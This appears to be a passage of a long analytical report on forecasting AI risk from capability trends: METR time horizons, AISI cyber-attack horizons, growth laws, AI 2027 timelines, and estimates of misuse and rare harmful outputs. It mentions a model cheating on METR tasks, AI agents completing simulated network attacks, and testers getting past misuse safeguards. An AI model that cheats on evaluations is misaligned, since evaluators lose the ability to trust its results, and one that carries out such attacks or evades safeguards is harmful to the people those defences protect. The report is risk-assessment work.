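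METR used other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible way to interpret a broken measurement. But if evaluators use the trend to interpret a new result, they can't also use that result as an independent test of the trend.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just 5 of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR compared its estimates with measured times on other tasks and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate was too high.

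The shortage already existed in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in METR's data fell in that range. It argues that an AI company could raise its score by improving its models on the topics those tasks cover, sometimes without meaning to.

METR publishes new results on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of early September 2026, the tracker's log of updates ended on 8 May, with Mythos Preview still the newest model. The most widely used series therefore stopped at roughly the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure, and the lack of later entries doesn't show that progress slowed.

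### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month, or 167 hours, is the milestone that Kwa and colleagues chose. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Getting from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and from 3.1 to 167 takes 5.8. Multiplying by each doubling time gives the wait, in months:

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
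|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 17 | 25 | 37 |

Counted from spring 2026, the six dates range from early 2027 to the first half of 2029. All of them come from the same model and the same organisation's data. Changing the data window moves the date by 12 months in the first row and 20 months in the second, and requiring 80% success adds 7 to 15 months.

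METR reported the 16-hour horizon as a lower bound, so the waits in the first row are too long if the true horizon is longer. If it were 32 hours, each wait would be shorter by one doubling time, about three to six months.

The range of estimates is even wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. If cheating counts as failure, a one-month horizon is 11 to 25 months away. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating shortens the estimate to 4 to 8 months, and counting them as successes means AI has already passed a one-month horizon.

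It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with other people. None of the tasks requires a model to interact repeatedly with a person, so METR can't tell whether a model with a very long horizon would need regular feedback from a manager. One month of work, 167 hours, is more than five times as long as the longest task in the set, and nobody has tested whether the definition of a horizon still works at that length.

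### A straight line and an exponential

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a different yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

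Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Since 2024, the best score has risen roughly linearly.

This doesn't contradict METR's exponential. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If E is the index and E₀ and h₀ are today's values, then:

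h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

An index that rises by 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a horizon that doubles three times a year, so the same progress is linear when measured by the index and eightfold a year when measured by the horizon. In METR's formula, a model's odds of success depend on the difference between the logarithms of its horizon, h, and the task length, t. Plotting the logarithm of h instead of h itself turns the exponential curve into a line much like Epoch's.

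Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about 14 months apart and differ by 20 points. At 5 points per doubling, that is four doublings, or one every three and a half months, which lies between METR's two faster estimates. This only weakly supports METR's trend, because the 5-point conversion comes from comparing the two measures.

Forecasters can go wrong when they treat one scale as capability itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's 80% horizon to 2030 and concludes that AI would then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. The paper adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Even if it does, 5,000 is a ratio of task lengths. On Epoch's index, the same growth would be a gain of about 61 points, not a 5,000-fold increase.

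In a hazard model, a hazard proportional to the time horizon grows exponentially, while one proportional to Epoch's index follows the much slower logarithmic rule. Epoch cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in its index.

### Cyber task lengths

The closest yardstick for forecasts of cyberattacks comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It applies the time horizon method to tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI measures the time horizon at 80% reliability and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

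In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second, so a forecast based on the November estimate would have been badly out of date within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

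The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time only moves it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Like METR's, it is based on few long tasks. Only six are eight hours or longer, and none is longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, using 80% reliability and models since late 2024, and got 4.2 months. At that rate, starting from 3.1 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in about 24 months, near the middle of the range in the table. The agreement between the two organisations' results is encouraging, but the results aren't fully independent, because software and hacking are related skills and both trends come from the same few companies' models.

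The token limit, another calibration choice, lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms but understates what an attacker with more money could do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit, and performance would probably still have improved with more.

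### Test tasks and real harm

METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Real operations are messier, and an attacker also faces people trying to stop the attack. In its original study, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

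AISI's simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, come closer to a real operation. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The results are good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack once it is inside a weak network, but much weaker evidence of how often it would get into a well-defended one or stay there unnoticed.

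The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between tests and reality is constant. If real attacks are always 10 times harder than the test tasks suggest, the measured growth rate is still right and the danger comes 3.3 doublings later, or 10 months at an 89-day doubling time. If defenders or real-world complications become a bigger obstacle as attacks get longer, the gap widens and the measured growth rate is too high.

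Some evidence suggests that growth trends in capability carry over between fields even when capability levels don't. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth, though with less robust data. Human working time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

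These measurements barely cover some routes to catastrophe. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development, but they include almost nothing about making a biological weapon. Epoch's general index is broader, but a highly specialised model can score low on it despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch's separate cyber index is a better measure for a hacking model.

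Amodei's warning about a botnet depends on how quickly AI is improving at attacking actively defended networks. AISI has not yet measured that rate, although it is now adding active defences to its tests.

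## Exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off

A measured doubling time describes past growth. A forecaster still has to decide whether future doublings will take the same amount of time, less or more, and the measurements are usually consistent with all three.

### Three growth laws

Let h₀ be today's time horizon and D the length of the next doubling in months. Under exponential growth every doubling takes D months, so the horizon after t months is:

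h = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Superexponential growth can follow many different curves. In the one that AI forecasters have used most, each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before. If D is 10 months and s is 10%, the doublings take 10 months, 9 months, 8.1 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to only D/s, or 100 months. The horizon is:

h = h₀ × (1 − st/D)^(−p), where p = ln 2 / ln(1/(1 − s))

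At t = D/s the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

h = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1)e^(−gt))

The horizon h grows almost exponentially, at rate g, while it is far below the ceiling K. Its proportional growth rate is g(1 − h/K), which falls to half of g when the horizon reaches K/2. This is the inflection point, after which each month adds less to the horizon than the month before.

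Suppose a horizon has grown 64-fold in two years. The table shows all three curves fitted to that growth, with s at 10% for the superexponential curve and a ceiling at 20 times today's horizon for the logistic one. The figures are multiples of today's horizon.

| Time | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 12 months ago | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
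| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In 6 months | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| In 12 months | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| In 24 months | 16 | 64 | 1.3 million |
| Eventually | 20 | No limit | Infinite after 27 months |

The curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.4 over the past two years, which is less than METR's usual error for a single model, but two years from now they differ by a factor of 80,000.

The three curves differ much less in when they reach a nearby threshold than a distant one. If danger begins at 10 times today's horizon, the superexponential curve reaches it in 8 months, the exponential in 13 and the logistic in 17. If danger begins at 100 times today's horizon, the superexponential curve reaches it in 14 months and the exponential in 27, but the logistic never does.

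Suppose the hazard of catastrophe starts at 0.1% a year and grows in proportion to the horizon. The probability of catastrophe within one year is then between 0.3% and 1% under all three growth laws. Within two years, it is about 1.4% for the logistic curve, 3% for the exponential and almost 100% for the superexponential.

### The AI 2027 model

The best-known superexponential forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone. 2027 was never quite the team's central estimate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the year roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

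The scenario's timelines model forecasts when AI will reach a capability milestone, the "superhuman coder", and doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The simpler version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster thought six weeks would be enough. Each put about 40% weight on exponential growth and 40% on superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model then sped up every curve to account for AI's help with AI research.

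AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projected a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and 20 months later, in September 2028, with the exponential one, keeping the other settings at their median values.

Critics objected in 2025 that the superexponential curve determined the forecast almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling of the horizon takes D months and each later doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after D/s months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. With D at 4.5 months and s at 10%, this happens after 45 months.

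The time horizon must double about 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to ten years of work. Leaving out the speed-up from AI research, that takes 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the superexponential one. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, the exponential curve would take almost 20 years, but the superexponential one would take only 45 months. Measuring today's horizon more accurately therefore improves the date in an ordinary exponential forecast but barely changes it in a superexponential one, which depends almost entirely on D and s.

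The model fixed s at 10% in every superexponential run, based on rather thin evidence. One critic fitted METR's data with two superexponential formulas, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached only a few months of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland also agreed that the forecast's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. This is a large concession, but it doesn't rule out that date.

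### Must the horizon become infinite?

The theoretical case for a superexponential curve is that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must rise faster than exponentially before then.

A toy model that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite makes this more concrete. A person's performance on a task rises with the time spent on it, and so does an AI's. The AI starts higher because it is fast and knows a lot, but the person improves more quickly with extra time. If both lines are straight, they cross at:

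t* = (AI's head start) / (person's rate of improvement − AI's rate)

The AI has the advantage on tasks shorter than t*. As the AI gets better at using extra time, the denominator in the formula for t* shrinks towards zero, so t* goes to infinity. This happens even if the AI's rate improves at a constant pace.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, because someone who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of programming. The reader compared this to chess programs, which beat every grandmaster but still can't solve infinitely hard puzzles. The reader also doubted the straight lines, because an AI's performance usually rises more and more slowly as it gets more computing time, then levels off.

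Whether an AI's horizon can become infinite depends on how the horizon is defined. METR's horizon depends only on the model's own success rate, so if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even when the AI beats every human at every length. The toy model's horizon can become infinite because it compares the AI with a person. The argument therefore shows that this second kind of horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential. It doesn't show when the bend begins or give a reason to choose 10% for s.

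### The rebuilt model and its revisions

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the new one put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential result. It kept superexponential growth as its central case, so the delay came from elsewhere:

- About two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI research before full automation. The old model had ignored the way software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help.
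- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year.
- Including the computing power that experiments need added another year.
- Revised settings, mostly for the growth of the time horizon, added the last year.

AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its authors' views more than new evidence about AI did, which is a reason to be cautious about a date from either version. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the new model.

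Kokotajlo also tested the growth law directly. The new model's main milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Switching his settings from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the forecast date by five years, to 2034. But exponential growth with a four-month doubling time, which is closer to the recent trend, gave a date of 2030. A forecaster who rejects superexponential growth can therefore still predict a date within about a year of one who accepts it.

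He leaned against treating the recent acceleration as the start of the singularity, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, and the theory gives no reason to expect superexponential growth on those.

By April 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his assumed current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's new task set showed faster growth and newer models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

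Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. The required horizon is a judgement about what a time horizon means in practice, and informed people disagree widely about it, with Lifland having set it at 125 years in December.

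AI Futures Project also graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continues, the group expects an automated coder in 2028. This date is consistent with the slower pace, because the scenario reaches its superhuman coder about two years after publication, and two years of progress at 65% speed takes about three.

However, the grade is weak evidence about the growth law, because the scenario's most extreme acceleration comes in 2027 and a comparison covering 2025 mostly tests the part of the curve where all three laws match. The authors also graded their own predictions. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published another update, which adds methods for forecasting coding automation from uplift and revenue.

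### When AI research speeds itself up

Growth can also become superexponential when AI does AI research, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. This loop accelerates only if the extra research more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Li and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

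dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last and A becomes infinite at a finite date. The condition for a runaway is therefore r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Li and colleagues take their central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. These values make r about 1.39, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. But one estimate of r has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both runaway growth and a slowdown.

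In the rebuilt AI Futures model, the equivalent condition is that better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, can make each doubling faster than the last without more computing power or better coding. With median settings, each doubling would instead take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In the AI 2027 model with median settings, each doubling had taken only about 70% as long as the one before.

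Companies can report how much they use AI in research, but that doesn't measure r. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents for 3.1 working days per human working day in its research organisation. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't measure how much effective research the agents do, or how fast ideas are getting harder to find.

### How precisely anyone could predict the date

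The equation gives a single date for the runaway. Li and colleagues replace its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as capability grows. Each improvement multiplies capability by some factor. They prove that whether a runaway happens still depends only on whether r is above 1. The randomness turns the single date into a range of possible dates.

If each improvement doubles capability and r is 1.39, the average time left before the runaway is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When doublings take 4.5 months, the runaway is 19 months away on average, with a range of 10 to 32 months. Later, when doublings take one month, it is about 4 months away, with a range of 2 to 7 months. The range narrows in months but never relative to the time left, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly.

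If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and must be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it therefore has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months, so in the 4.5-month example it is already too late to reach that probability.

Runaway growth is also hard to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating. If each improvement doubles capability, their lower bound implies that the observer must see at least six to keep the chance of mistaking either pattern for the other at 5% or below. By then, at most a fifth of the original expected time remains. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer can tell much earlier.

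Uncertainty about r widens the range further. For an illustrative distribution that matches the published interval, the chance of a runaway is 74%. If one happens, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only under the unrealistic assumption that every improvement helps with research immediately. Li and colleagues prove that in their version with a fixed delay, however short, capability stays finite at every date. It can still grow far faster than exponentially. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months in the long run.

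### The population doomsday of 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. In simplified form, their formula was:

N = C / (t* − t)

The population N doubles each time the number of years left until the singularity, t*, halves, so every doubling takes half as long as the one before. N becomes infinite at t*, which the fit put on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing about a month before that date, observe that the world's population is still finite.

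The formula did well for a long time. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go. For 1993, with half that time left, the formula implies 6 billion, and the true figure was about 5.5 billion. For mid-2023 it implies 60 billion, but the true figure was about 8 billion.

Population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Nothing in the earlier data showed that this would happen. The formula made fairly good predictions for three decades, then failed badly over the next three. The case shows that a good fit over a very long period is weak evidence for a singularity, though it doesn't show that AI growth will slow, since AI research has different limits from population growth.

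### The case that growth is already slowing

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that AI time horizons may be following a logistic curve. They fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but put its inflection point far in the future.

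The two teams measured errors differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimise the error in the horizon itself, so a one-hour error counts the same for every model. Because the oldest models had horizons of only seconds, the newest models largely determine the curve.

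By that second measure, the logistic curve had less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve wasn't meant to minimise that error. The logistic curve also has an extra adjustable number, and both teams tested their curves only on the data they used to fit them.

Later models give a better test of the single logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. Leading models had horizons of one to four hours in 2025, which implies a ceiling of at most about eight hours. METR's newer task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment raises the ceiling to about 12 hours. In spring 2026, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so the curve has failed.

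Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better, partly because it predicted a later slowdown. It splits a model's capability into two parts:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning. "Reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in late 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the fit puts the inflection points in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning.

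This model plausibly explains why growth has looked exponential for so long. As one technology levels off, another takes over, and because their contributions multiply, the total keeps rising steeply. Ge and colleagues prove for a simplified version that the product levels off only after the last technology passes its inflection point. In their view, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. A straight line fitted to past data can't show whether the next one will arrive.

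The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, so results from before then do little to show which is right. The new horizons from early 2026 count slightly against both, because they were above METR's long-run trend. Supporters could make the two-part model fit by moving the inflection point for reasoning or adding a third technology, but a model that can be adjusted to fit any surprise is hard to test.

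The test is whether horizons level off after July 2026, but as of early September METR's tracker had no entries later than May. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had worried that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people doing them. Nobody could then use horizons to tell steady growth from a singularity, and a plateau would be just as hard to detect.

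## What more attacker effort buys

Better AI makes each attack more likely to succeed. Attackers can also attack more often or put more effort into each attack. A forecast that assumes this effort will grow needs its own calculation of the effect and its own evidence for the growth, separate from those for better AI.

### The parts of attacker effort

Let N be the number of actors, m the number of attempts each of them makes per year, and t the time, money or computation that goes into one attempt. N and m multiply to give the attempts per year, a. Spending more on an attempt works differently, by raising the probability p that it succeeds. The expected number of successes per year is:

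a × p(t), where a = N × m

Two of the kinds of uplift that Murray and colleagues distinguish correspond directly to variables in this formula. Volume uplift is the value of a with AI divided by its value without AI, and efficacy uplift is the same ratio for p.

If attempts succeed independently of each other, the hazard rate is a × p, so growth in the number of attempts multiplies growth in their chance of success. If p doubles every 7 months and a doubles every 12, the hazard doubles every 4.4 months. In the earlier five-year example, a hazard that started at 0.1% a year and doubled every 7 months gave a 27% probability of catastrophe. If the number of attempts also doubles every year, that probability rises to more than 99%.

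An attacker with a fixed amount of effort has to choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. Suppose a one-month attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a six-month attempt 12% of the time. Six short attempts then have about a 6% chance of at least one success, half that of the single long one. If the long attempt worked only 3% of the time, the short ones would be the better choice. A forecaster who knows only that total effort has doubled therefore can't tell how much the danger has grown.

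### Repeating an attempt

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so np is the cumulative hazard. If p is one in 10,000, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of success and two hundred give 2%. Doubling n nearly doubles a small risk but raises a large one by a smaller factor. Going from 10,000 attempts to 20,000 raises the chance from 63% to 86%.

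In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, for an average of one harmful answer a day. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful answer by multiplying the number of queries by the chance per query (P ≈ np), which gives 100% for a day. The exact formula gives 63% for a day and 99.9% for a week.

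The formula badly overstates the chance of success when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a target has a 2% chance of having some weakness, and each attempt on a weak target works half the time. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. A hundred independent attempts at 1% each would give a 63% chance of at least one success, but a hundred attempts on this one target give only a 2% chance, because 98% of the time it has no weakness.

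Angell and colleagues found some of both patterns when they put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in its single default response, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random tries. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so more than 80% of the questions never produced a harmful answer. If every question had carried the same 0.3% chance per try, practically all of them would have produced one. Ordinary rewordings of a question could also shift the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so varied attempts can achieve much more than the same number of identical ones. The models didn't use extended reasoning, and an AI judge decided which answers were harmful, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

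### A model of misuse by novices

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly risk from attacker effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, for example by making a dangerous pathogen. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

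The calculation goes as follows:

1. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, a, the expected damage from a success, D, and the distribution f(t) of the time that people invest before they stop.
2. They estimate how the probability of success rises with time invested, once without AI and once with an assistant that has no safeguards.
3. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer measures how long this takes them. Adding that time stretches the success curve, so that progress which took one month with the unprotected assistant might take four.
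4. The yearly risk is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The integral is the average probability of success over all attempts.
5. Subtracting the risk without AI leaves the assistant's uplift.

(The printed formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a slip, since the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

Here is an invented example:

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguards |
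|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.0375% | 0.57% | 0.075% |

With 20 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is 0.7% without AI, 11% with the unprotected assistant and 1.5% with safeguards. The safeguards lower the chance of success by using up time, which most people in the example don't have enough of, but they never make success impossible.

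### If attempts double every year

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. They accept that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative. Here, that would mean choosing a number high enough to cover any growth. Attempts that double yearly grow by just 6% in a month, so assuming a fixed number matters much less in their safety case, which covers only about the next month, than it would over several years.

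In the example with safeguards, 20 attempts a year add up to 100 over five years, with a 7% chance of at least one success. If the annual number doubles every year, the total is 620 attempts (20, 40, 80, 160 and 320), and the chance rises to 37%. More than half of the attempts come in the last year. Expected damage also grows with the number of attempts, so a risk that starts at a tenth of the developer's limit reaches it after 3.3 years, even if neither the assistant nor the safeguards change.

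The effect of the extra attempts also depends on who makes them. If all 520 come from people who give up after a month, the safeguards in the example stop every one, and the five-year chance stays at 7%. If those people could use an equally capable AI without safeguards, their attempts alone would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success.

Using one value of a throughout also leaves out volume uplift. If the protected assistant raises the number of attempts from 20 to 40 a year, the expected successes it adds triple, from 0.0075 to 0.0225 a year.

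Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent. This assumption doesn't affect expected damage, which depends only on averages, but it does affect the estimated chance of at least one success. If one newly discovered weakness helps all attackers at once, successes will come in clusters.

Clymer and colleagues simulate that situation by supposing that somebody finds a way past the safeguards that works on any request. In their example run, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, and the developer has promised to fix such problems within one month. The risk rises slowly because attempts to cause harm take months. They acknowledge that a one-month fix would be too slow if users could cause the harm within days. The simulation also keeps the rate of attempts unchanged after the discovery, which seems optimistic because news of a weakness would probably attract more people.

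### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer can test far fewer queries than users will send. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from the near misses in a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

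For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a forbidden answer, even if the answer it actually gave was harmless. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score above ψ:

ln S = B − kψ

The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives:

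ψ = (B + ln n)/k

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample follows the Gumbel distribution. When it does, the upper tail forms roughly a straight line on this plot.

Suppose one test query in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. Every tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score. These scores correspond to a 0.06% chance of a forbidden answer for the most dangerous of 1,000 queries, 1.1% for the most dangerous of 10,000 and 6.6% for the most dangerous of 100,000. If the number of queries doubles every year, the highest score rises by 0.15 each year.

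The chance that at least one of n queries gets a forbidden answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability pᵢ for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

They tested the method on two Claude models and the base versions of both, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated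 the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Larger tests cut the typical error from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000. But the line is still fitted to ten points, so small chance differences in which queries the test includes can change its slope. In the invented example, if each tenfold increase in queries added 0.3 or 0.7 to the highest score instead of 0.5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.7% or 16% instead of 6.6%.

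Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain where the errors come from. Random noise in the top scores tends to push the forecast too high, which fits the mostly high forecasts of Jones and colleagues. A tail that curves can push it either way. The most worrying error occurs when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. The forecast is then too low, and nothing in the test reveals it. If one query in a hundred million is of that kind, a test of a million queries will probably miss it, but ten billion real queries will include about a hundred.

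On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried. They measured a mild failure, a reply beginning with an offensive word, but the method would have the same problem with a serious one. To correct this, they train the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60.

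Other work from 2026 improves the inputs. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of it and correcting for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded questions predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was an easy test because they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same question would have landed on both sides. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense when underestimates are the dangerous ones.

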